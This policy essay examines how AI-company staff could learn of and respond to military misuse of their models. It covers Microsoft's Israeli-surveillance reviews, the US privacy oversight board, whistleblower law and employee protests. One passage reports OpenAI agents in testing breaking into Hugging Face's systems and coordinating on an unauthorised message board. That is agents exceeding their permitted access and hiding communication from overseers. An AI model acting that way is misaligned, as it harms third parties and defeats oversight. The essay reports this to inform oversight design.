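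The investigators read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open any of the military's files. At least some of the evidence that the first reviewers missed was therefore in the company's own records. That evidence is also hard to reconcile with the Israeli military's denial, though a spokesperson might argue that buying storage is not the same as working together.

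### Why the first review missed it

According to further *Guardian* reporting relayed by Arab News, the May finding is understood to have relied on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel. Executives in the United States had begun to suspect that some of these employees had concealed details out of loyalty to their country. Several of those who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it. The claims come from unnamed sources and do not prove that any employee lied.

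Secrecy rules could also have kept employees quiet. Microsoft promised in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* to re-examine how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States, and to make sure that employees understand what the rules require of them. Microsoft did not link this to the failure of the first review, but an employee with an Israeli clearance may have to withhold from her American managers what they most need to know. An AI company's embedded engineers are the people best placed to tell a reviewer about classified use, and they would be under similar restrictions.

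The reviewers also had different questions to investigate. The May review focused on whether the technology had harmed people. That is hard to establish from a company's records, because an invoice for storage does not show whether a recording led to an airstrike. The August allegation concerned a specific unit, type of data and country, and an invoice could support parts of it. This only partly excuses the first reviewers, because they had also cleared the ministry of breaking the terms of service, and AP had already reported the link between Azure and mass surveillance.

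The most important change was probably the new evidence from outside. Smith thanked the *Guardian* and acknowledged that some of its sources "had information we could not access" because of Microsoft's promises to customers. A reviewer who may speak only to people management selects would not meet such sources.

### What Microsoft published

Microsoft had promised in August to publish the factual findings. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reports that Microsoft announced the end of the process in June 2026, but the company published its own summary rather than Covington's report. It wrote there that Covington had finished its work after the September announcement and that the factual findings had not changed. It also disclosed that the unnamed firm in the first review had been a law firm too, so hiring outside lawyers had not been enough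 to make that review reliable.

The summary omits much that staff might want to know. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* notes that nobody examined the contents of the military's data and that Microsoft did not mention staff departures at its Israeli subsidiary. In September, Microsoft refused to tell AP whether Unit 8200 was the customer it had cut off, or how it would stop the surveillance from being moved to another of the military's hundreds of subscriptions. Without Covington's report, employees cannot tell whether the lawyers investigated those subscriptions.

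Even so, Smith's email gave uncleared employees grounds to object. They learned which customer and services were involved, where the data was, and that the company considered the matter serious enough to cut off service. They learned this within two months of the *Guardian*'s report, although the storage project had begun years earlier. Microsoft has since let employees use an internal portal to anonymously report concerns about how it develops or deploys its technology, which could help a future reviewer find leads before a newspaper does.

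A reviewer could try the same approach at an AI company, starting with invoices and messages. At Anthropic, she would find less than at OpenAI and would also need records from Palantir or Amazon. She would also face stricter secrecy than Microsoft's reviewers, who did not open the customer's files because of Microsoft's privacy commitments. At a Pentagon supplier, even an engineer's email might be classified, so a reviewer without a clearance could be limited to invoices.

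### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

In the United States, cleared outsiders on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board already examine secret counterterrorism programmes and report to the public on whether the programmes respect Americans' rights. The board is an independent agency with five seats, shared between the parties. The president nominates its members and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms. Members and their staff can read classified records.

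The board's best-known report, from January 2014, concerned the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. A majority of its members concluded that the statute the government relied on did not authorise the programme. The board also found no instance involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. It published both findings with the government's permission, and the following year Congress ended bulk collection under that statute. But the board had undertaken the review only after Edward Snowden exposed the programme.

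The board's staff published another report in April 2026, on Section 702 surveillance. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a commentary by a supporter of the programme, summarises its finding that the FBI followed the latest rules on searching for Americans 98.5 percent of the time.

The staff also explained why the FBI had not recorded searches made with its "filtering" tool, a dropdown menu that narrowed the results of an existing search to particular people. Officials had not originally regarded this as a new search. The FBI now has to record each use. Readers could not learn this from an annual total. The explanation does not settle the Brennan Center's complaint that agencies used similar tools later, and a compliance rate cannot include searches that nobody recorded.

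Other parts of the report show how a cleared reviewer can become less informative. The staff passed on an assurance from the Justice Department about which companies must help with the surveillance under a widened definition. Unless the staff also checked that assurance, readers are getting a government attestation secondhand. Secrecy made another section, on vetting people who want to enter the country, so vague that the commentator doubted whether the public had enough facts for a debate. A reviewer should therefore say, for each finding, whether she verified it herself or accepted someone's word.

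### The loss of the board's quorum

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all three of the board's Democratic members, according to The Record's *Democrat members of US surveillance watchdog fired after refusing to resign*. One of them, the chair, had already planned to leave. The board needs at least three members for a quorum, and only one, a Republican, remained. Without a quorum, the board could not open or close projects, though its staff could continue work that members had already approved, according to The Record. The board had worked for several years on a study of facial recognition at airports. In an interview in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*, a speaker involved in the work said that the board could not release the study without a quorum.

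The board had lost its quorum before. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) describes members hurrying to finish several classified reports, including a "deep dive" on the CIA, before two of them left. The public would not have known from the board's silence whether it had found anything.

A federal judge ruled in 2025 that two of the members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, had been illegally dismissed. The government's appeal was still before the D.C. Circuit in November 2026. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* that their lawyer told the judges Congress had meant the board to be independent, since it had moved the board out of the president's executive office and removed a key clause from the law. James (2026) warns in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties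 Watchdog* that the outcome could affect other agencies too.

The board might have jurisdiction over some uses of AI, such as analysing intercepted messages for counterterrorism. It has no general mandate to check whether the Pentagon keeps to its contracts with AI companies, and it does not answer to the companies' staff.

### Evaluators and auditors at AI companies in 2026

AI companies have begun to let outsiders investigate them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the break-in on the same day in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the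 agents joined the attack.

These details were embarrassing for OpenAI, so outside evaluators can evidently publish bad news about a company whose records they need. However, Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack in July. The attack also took place during OpenAI's own testing, so the evaluators had no military customer's secrets to protect.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators within the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal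 Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

No public account describes the pledges or the accord as covering classified use. An evaluator at Anthropic would find no Pentagon prompts to read, and one at OpenAI could not open logs of classified requests without a clearance and a need to know. An auditor could more easily check a company's own procedures, such as whether anyone responds when a classifier raises an alarm. This would be useful to know, but a customer can still break the limits even when the company's procedures are good.

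The companies could extend either arrangement by asking the Pentagon to clear a few of the evaluators, and the contract could give those evaluators a need to know. NSPM-11 does not forbid this.

### Who controls the reviewer

The table compares Microsoft's second review and the oversight board with terms that would better suit AI staff.

| | Microsoft's second review | The oversight board | Better terms for AI staff |
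|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewer? | Microsoft | The president, with the Senate's consent | Independent directors, from a list that safety staff accept |
| Who pays? | Microsoft | Congress | The company, in advance, for a fixed term |
| Who grants clearances? | Microsoft mentioned none | The executive branch | The government, with cleared substitutes ready |
| Who can dismiss the reviewer? | Microsoft | The president claims the power; the courts are deciding | Independent directors, for a stated cause that they announce to staff |
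| Who controls the published text? | Microsoft wrote the summary | The board or its staff, after officials remove secrets | The reviewer, after officials remove secrets |

Microsoft controlled almost everything about the second review and still announced an unwelcome result. A company can therefore report honestly on itself, especially when outsiders already hold some of the evidence. The board had a statute, a budget and fixed terms, but the president still stopped most of its new work, without editing anything it wrote. Formal independence matters most when nobody outside yet knows about a problem, because managers or officials can then hide it with little risk.

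Whatever the terms of the review, the government would grant the clearances, so it could exclude a critical reviewer by refusing or withdrawing hers. The company cannot prevent this, but it could nominate several reviewers at the start and tell staff how many remained cleared. Because clearing a replacement takes time, having several reviewers would also let a review continue if one left. Any remaining reviewer should be able to finish and release a report, so that the lack of a quorum could not block it.

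### When a clean report should reassure staff

A reviewer's chance of finding a violation depends on how much of the use she can see. Suppose, as before, that a researcher puts the chance of a violation at 10 percent. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 90 percent of violations in the records she may open and never raises a false alarm. If those records cover all use, a clean report lowers the researcher's estimate to about 1 percent. If they cover only 60 percent of use, and a violation is equally likely to occur in any part of it, the reviewer's chance of catching it is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percent. A clean report lowers the estimate only to about 5 percent in that case.

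The company could weaken the report further by looking for a friendlier reviewer. Suppose management quietly hires a second reviewer whenever the first finds a violation, and shows staff only a clean report. Staff will then see a clean report unless both reviewers find the violation. If each has an independent 54 percent chance of finding it, a clean report leaves the researcher's estimate of the chance of a violation at about 7 percent. Management should therefore tell staff about every appointment, and the report's due date, before the review begins.

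The announcement should also list the questions the reviewer will ask. A reviewer who asks only whether a model "harmed people" may miss a breach that she could have proved from an invoice, as Microsoft's first reviewers may have. It would be better to ask about each limit in the contract separately, for example whether analysts used purchased data to track Americans, or whether an excluded agency sent requests through another office.

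The reviewer should be able to choose her own records and witnesses. She should check what embedded engineers tell her against accounts, invoices and logs, and interview people who do not depend on the customer for their work. Employees and outsiders should have a secure way to send her evidence. If a credible new allegation appears after a report that found no wrongdoing, the company should have to reopen the review, as Microsoft did nine days after the *Guardian*'s article.

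Covington in 2025, the oversight board in 2014 and METR in 2026 all investigated problems that had already been exposed. A reviewer who makes routine quarterly visits has no such lead and may do much worse. The company could test how well she does by staging violations, and publish the share she finds.

The outside reviewer's report should state what proportion of use her records covered, which requests for access were refused by officials or managers, and which findings depend on other people's statements. Government reviewers should remove only classified facts, mark each removal, and meet a deadline. They should not be able to change her conclusion from "I could not determine this" to "I found no violation".

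Microsoft's May 2025 statement would not have met most of these terms. The company disclosed two important gaps in what it could see, but employees did not know who the outside reviewer was, what the reviewer had asked to see, or whether the conclusion was in the reviewer's own words, so they had little reason to be reassured by the statement, even before the *Guardian* published its report.

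## Whether informed staff can act on what they learn

Suppose an uncleared researcher receives a credible report that an agency spent six weeks using her company's model to trace Americans through purchased data. She can question her managers, refuse to work on the next version, petition with colleagues, tell someone outside the company, or resign. American law mainly protects employees who report crimes or catastrophic dangers, so she has little legal protection if the agency's use was lawful.

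### Questions and internal reports

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to let employees who manage the risk of serious incidents report dangers anonymously. Greenberg Traurig (2025), a law firm, explains that the company must update the employee every month and send its officers and directors a summary every quarter. A manager therefore cannot lawfully keep such a report from the board.

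But the law covers only extreme dangers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes lawful "activity of the federal government". Tracing protesters would not meet the threshold, and the Pentagon would probably call it lawful. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the definition also leaves out a cyberattack or killing that a person directs the model to carry out, whatever the scale.

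The researcher would have a stronger claim if her company had misled the public. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their published safety frameworks, and any employee may report a violation to the authorities. An older California law protects employees who tell a government agency or a manager about what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. It might cover reports of illegal surveillance, but not of a lawful use that crosses a company's red line. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue and the state can fine it up to $10,000, which LawAI considers too little to deter a large developer.

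Congress has not passed a whistleblower law specifically for AI workers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through the Senate in late September. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

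Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a separate House package would replace state frontier safety laws, including California's, with federal rules. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what the party will do about AI.

Employees of Pentagon contractors do not need a clearance to use the existing protection for reporting to Congress or an inspector general. The researcher could use it if she suspected illegality, provided it covers her company's type of agreement.

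### Refusing a task

Most American employers can dismiss someone for refusing an assignment unless a specific law forbids it. The Senate passed a bill on 29 April 2026 that would extend whistleblower protection to federal contractors' employees who refuse to obey certain orders, according to Congress Docket's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025). The bill then went to the House.

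Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who had signed the Google employees' letter, stopped working without formally refusing to. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she began using sick leave and holiday to stay away the day after Google announced its classified agreement. She officially resigned on 20 October. Her project concerned electricity grids, so her absence probably made no difference to the Pentagon.

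An employee's refusal matters more if the company needs them to finish a military model, or if many employees refuse together. Liguori later said that she and her colleagues "should have gone on strike this year", HR NEWS reports in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

### Petitions and protests

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that political advocacy can be protected if it relates to their interests as employees. A petition for the right to decline military work would probably be easier to defend on this basis than one opposing a war. The Act does not protect supervisors, so many of the directors and vice presidents who signed the Google letter probably had less protection than their staff.

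Employees can also lose protection because of how they protest. In April 2024, Google workers held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Google fired about 28 people that week and more soon afterwards, saying they had disrupted its offices. Some denied taking part. According to Claims Journal, the workers filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, saying Google had unfairly fired or suspended about 50 people. The NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024) docket still listed the case as open in May 2026, with no entry after the original charge.

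SpaceX employees have even less recourse. The US labour board gave up oversight of the company in 2026, leaving them under a different labour law without equivalent protections, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX*. It is unclear whether the change affects staff at xAI, which SpaceX now owns.

### Disclosure and resignation

An employer could fire a researcher who gives a journalist an unclassified report, and perhaps sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement, but she would not risk prison as a cleared colleague who leaked secrets would. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but not to the press. The pending federal bill has a similar gap. AIWI (2026), an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to protect public disclosure when other channels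 have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent.

Some companies also restrict what people may say after they leave. Contracts at Google DeepMind in London forbade staff to criticise Google for the rest of their lives, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who quit in October 2026 over military work, said he had challenged the clause in a formal whistleblowing disclosure in September, but nothing had changed.

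Liguori told the BBC about the clause on 21 October, and current employees then found it in their own contracts. Nine days later, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who left. Google removed the lifetime restriction from new contracts but did not say whether it would amend existing ones. British law already voids such a clause where it blocks a protected disclosure, such as a report of a crime or a danger to health. The law may not protect someone who simply says that lawful military work is wrong.

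An employee can resign without anyone's permission, but she gives up her salary and often unvested shares. She also stops receiving the reports that prompted her to leave, and the company may lose one of the people most willing to act on bad news.

### The record of objections since 2018

The outcomes of earlier protests differ widely, as does what the protesters knew.

| Objection | What the objectors knew | What followed |
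|---|---|---|
| Google petition against Project Maven, 2018 | The project's purpose, from colleagues and the press | Google let the contract expire |
| Protests at Microsoft, 2025 | Details from leaked documents in the *Guardian* | Microsoft fired protesters, then cut off some Israeli military services |
| Joint letter by Google and OpenAI staff, February 2026 | Public reports of the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic | Both companies made classified agreements |
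| Protest over OpenAI's contract, 28 February to 2 March 2026 | The published contract excerpt | OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed two further sentences |
| Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation from OpenAI, March 2026 | Public terms, and anything she had learned as an executive | No published change to the contract |
| Google employees' letter, April 2026 | A press report that Google was negotiating | Google signed within about a day |
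| Complaints about DeepMind's lifetime clause, October 2026 | The text of their own contracts | Google said it would not enforce the clause |

In the Maven case, employees discussed the work on internal channels, and Gizmodo reported Google's role in March 2018. At the end of May, journalists published internal emails showing that managers expected the business to grow greatly. Within days, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It then adopted principles limiting its military work. In February 2025, less than seven years after the employees' victory, Google removed its pledge not to build weapons or surveillance technology, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026).

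In the joint letter of February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees asked their companies not to let anyone use their models for domestic surveillance or for killing without human oversight. By 3 March, 796 Google and 98 OpenAI employees had signed, according to AI News Hub's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon AI Deal After Altman Calls Rollout 'Opportunistic and Sloppy'* (2026), an AI-generated digest of a *Guardian* report. The signatories were reacting to Anthropic's public dispute, and there is no sign that they had seen their own companies' draft terms. Both companies later pointed to contract wording on surveillance and weapons that critics considered too weak.

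OpenAI's critics could point to something more definite, the gap over purchased data in the excerpt the company had published. Altman asked the Pentagon's Emil Michael to rework the text, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, backed the new terms and said the original wording had left too many questions open, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*.

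Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics operations since November 2024, announced her resignation on 7 March, after the change. She said OpenAI had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined" and called this "a governance concern first and foremost", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI hardware leader resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026). OpenAI responded by restating its red lines. She objected to how hastily the company had made the decision, and editing a clause afterwards could not change that.

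The Google employees who wrote a letter in April had no contract text. According to News India Times, their letter cited a report in The Information that Google was negotiating a deal like OpenAI's.

At Microsoft, the people who protested may not have been the people who supplied the facts. In August 2025, weeks after the *Guardian*'s report on Israeli surveillance, the company fired four employees over protests at its headquarters, including a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. The protesters were substantially right about the customer, and Microsoft's second review supported parts of the report a month later.

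### Why some objections succeeded

Management gave way over Maven, OpenAI's contract, Israel's use of Azure and the DeepMind clause. In each case, staff or journalists could point to a specific text or specific facts. The joint letter and the April letter had no such details, and neither stopped a deal. This fits the hypothesis that staff need specific information to succeed.

Specific information was evidently not enough to make Google drop the Project Nimbus contract, even though journalists have published many of its details. For example, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) recounts how documents leaked in October 2025 revealed a secret code by which Google and Amazon would tip off Israel if a court in another country ordered them to hand over Israel's data.

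Publicity could explain some of the successes. The American Bazaar reported that uninstalls of ChatGPT jumped by more than 295 percent on 28 February, and that Anthropic's Claude soon became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. OpenAI had reason to calm its customers even if it cared little about its staff's views. But the Google letter in April also received wide coverage without changing the outcome.

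Staff who might leave for a competitor can also influence a decision before they know its details. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent months considering whether employees would accept the move before it offered ChatGPT on the Pentagon's unclassified platform in February. By April, however, OpenAI, xAI and Google had all accepted the Pentagon's terms, so researchers who objected had fewer places to go. The protest at Google was also much smaller than in 2018, when about 4,000 people signed the Maven petition, nearly 5 percent of the roughly 85,000 employed by Google's parent company. In April 2026, 600 people signed, about 0.3 percent of some 190,000.

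Another explanation is that companies agree to demands that lose them little business. Maven was worth a few million dollars to Google. OpenAI added two sentences and kept its contract, and Microsoft kept most of its business with the Israeli military. By contrast, the April letter asked Google to give up classified work altogether. There are too few cases to separate the effect of specific information from the effect of a small demand. Specific information may also be part of the reason a demand is small, because staff who can identify a faulty clause can ask the company to fix it, while staff who know nothing about the terms can only ask it to refuse the deal.

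### Symbolic compliance

A company could also set up a channel mainly to look responsible. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Her paper *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) used a survey of 346 organisations to trace the spread of equal opportunity offices and anti-discrimination rules. She called these "symbolic structures" because they displayed a commitment to the law whether or not an employer's treatment of workers changed.

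Edelman, Erlanger and Lande then interviewed people who handled complaints at ten large organisations (*Internal Dispute Resolution*, 1993). They found that the handlers tended to treat discrimination complaints as personality clashes or bad management. This sometimes helped the worker who complained, but it hid whether the employer had broken the law. A liaison who reports that "some compliance issues arose and were resolved" could hide a breach of a red line in the same way.

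Courts made the problem worse. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated the existence of a grievance procedure or similar structure as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether it worked. In August 2025, Microsoft's managers similarly cited an earlier review that had missed the surveillance. Staff at an AI company could likewise treat the presence of a cleared researcher "in the loop" as evidence of oversight without asking whether the arrangement works.

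The comparison with equal opportunity offices probably understates the risk for AI staff, because uncleared researchers may not know that anyone misused their model, whereas a worker passed over for promotion at least knows that it happened. But Edelman's court study examined how judges treated structures such as these offices, and it does not prove that every office was ineffective.

Some formal offices gain influence. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. The share of women and Black employees in management rose most where employers made someone responsible for raising it, through a committee, a dedicated manager or a plan with goals. Diversity training did little by itself but worked better where someone had that responsibility. Edelman also recognised that the staff of a symbolic office could become advocates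 for its official purpose and push management further than it had intended to go.

Outside pressure helps too. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American factories that had promised to police their own pollution and found that they were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely inspected them and their competitors. Nobody inspects an AI company's classified safeguards on behalf of its staff, so a liaison or reviewer would need another source of influence.

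### Consequences fixed in advance

A company could give a report some force by deciding, before anyone has written it, what will happen if it is adverse or never arrives. Three responses would suit most cases:

- Reassignment: employees may move off work that supports the military customer within 30 days, without losing pay, rank or shares.
- A board vote: the independent directors meet within two weeks, vote on whether to continue, and tell staff the result.
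- Contract review: the company formally raises the finding with the government and decides by the next renewal date whether to extend the agreement.

Under these rules, an employee would not have to risk her job to get a response. The rules would also stop managers from deciding, after seeing a bad report, that it was not serious enough to matter. The right to reassignment should be in employment contracts so that staff can enforce it. Directors can promise to hold a vote, but they cannot promise to vote a particular way because they have a legal duty to use their own judgement.

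The consequences should also reflect how reliable the warning is. On the figures used earlier, the liaison's quarterly statement would be missing about once every two years, and 36 percent of those cases would involve no violation. That is reliable enough to justify reassignment and a directors' meeting, but probably not to end a contract automatically. Severe penalties would also give managers a stronger reason to choose a liaison who always signs.

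### What the contracts allow

Reassignment and board votes concern a company's own staff and directors. The published parts of OpenAI's and Google's agreements don't forbid either, although neither company has released its full contract. If many staff were reassigned at once, a company might struggle to provide the support it had promised, so it would need to train replacements and could stagger the moves.

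It is much harder for an AI company to promise to cut off service. An automatic suspension would conflict with Trump's June memorandum, which tells agencies not to let suppliers switch off military AI without approval. Outsiders also cannot check whether OpenAI negotiated the right to end its contract over a violation.

A company's contract can leave it little freedom to act on what its staff learn. The Project Nimbus contract prohibits Google and Amazon from shutting down their services or denying them to particular Israeli government bodies, Breese reports. Before Google bid, one of its lawyers warned that the company would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", according to an email quoted by HR NEWS. Microsoft's terms of service, by contrast, let it disable some of the Israeli military's subscriptions while continuing to supply others.

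A company can usually decline to renew an agreement without breaking it, as Google did with Maven. Promising to consider non-renewal after an adverse report would not interrupt a military operation. This matters because the D.C. Circuit accepted as grounds for blacklisting Anthropic a reasonable fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during operations. Officials could still cite a company's published list of responses to adverse reports as a sign that it was an unreliable supplier, so the company would be safer if the Pentagon acknowledged the list in the contract. The company could give staff a right to reassignment immediately, since that requires neither a clearance nor, as far as the published terms show, the Pentagon's consent.
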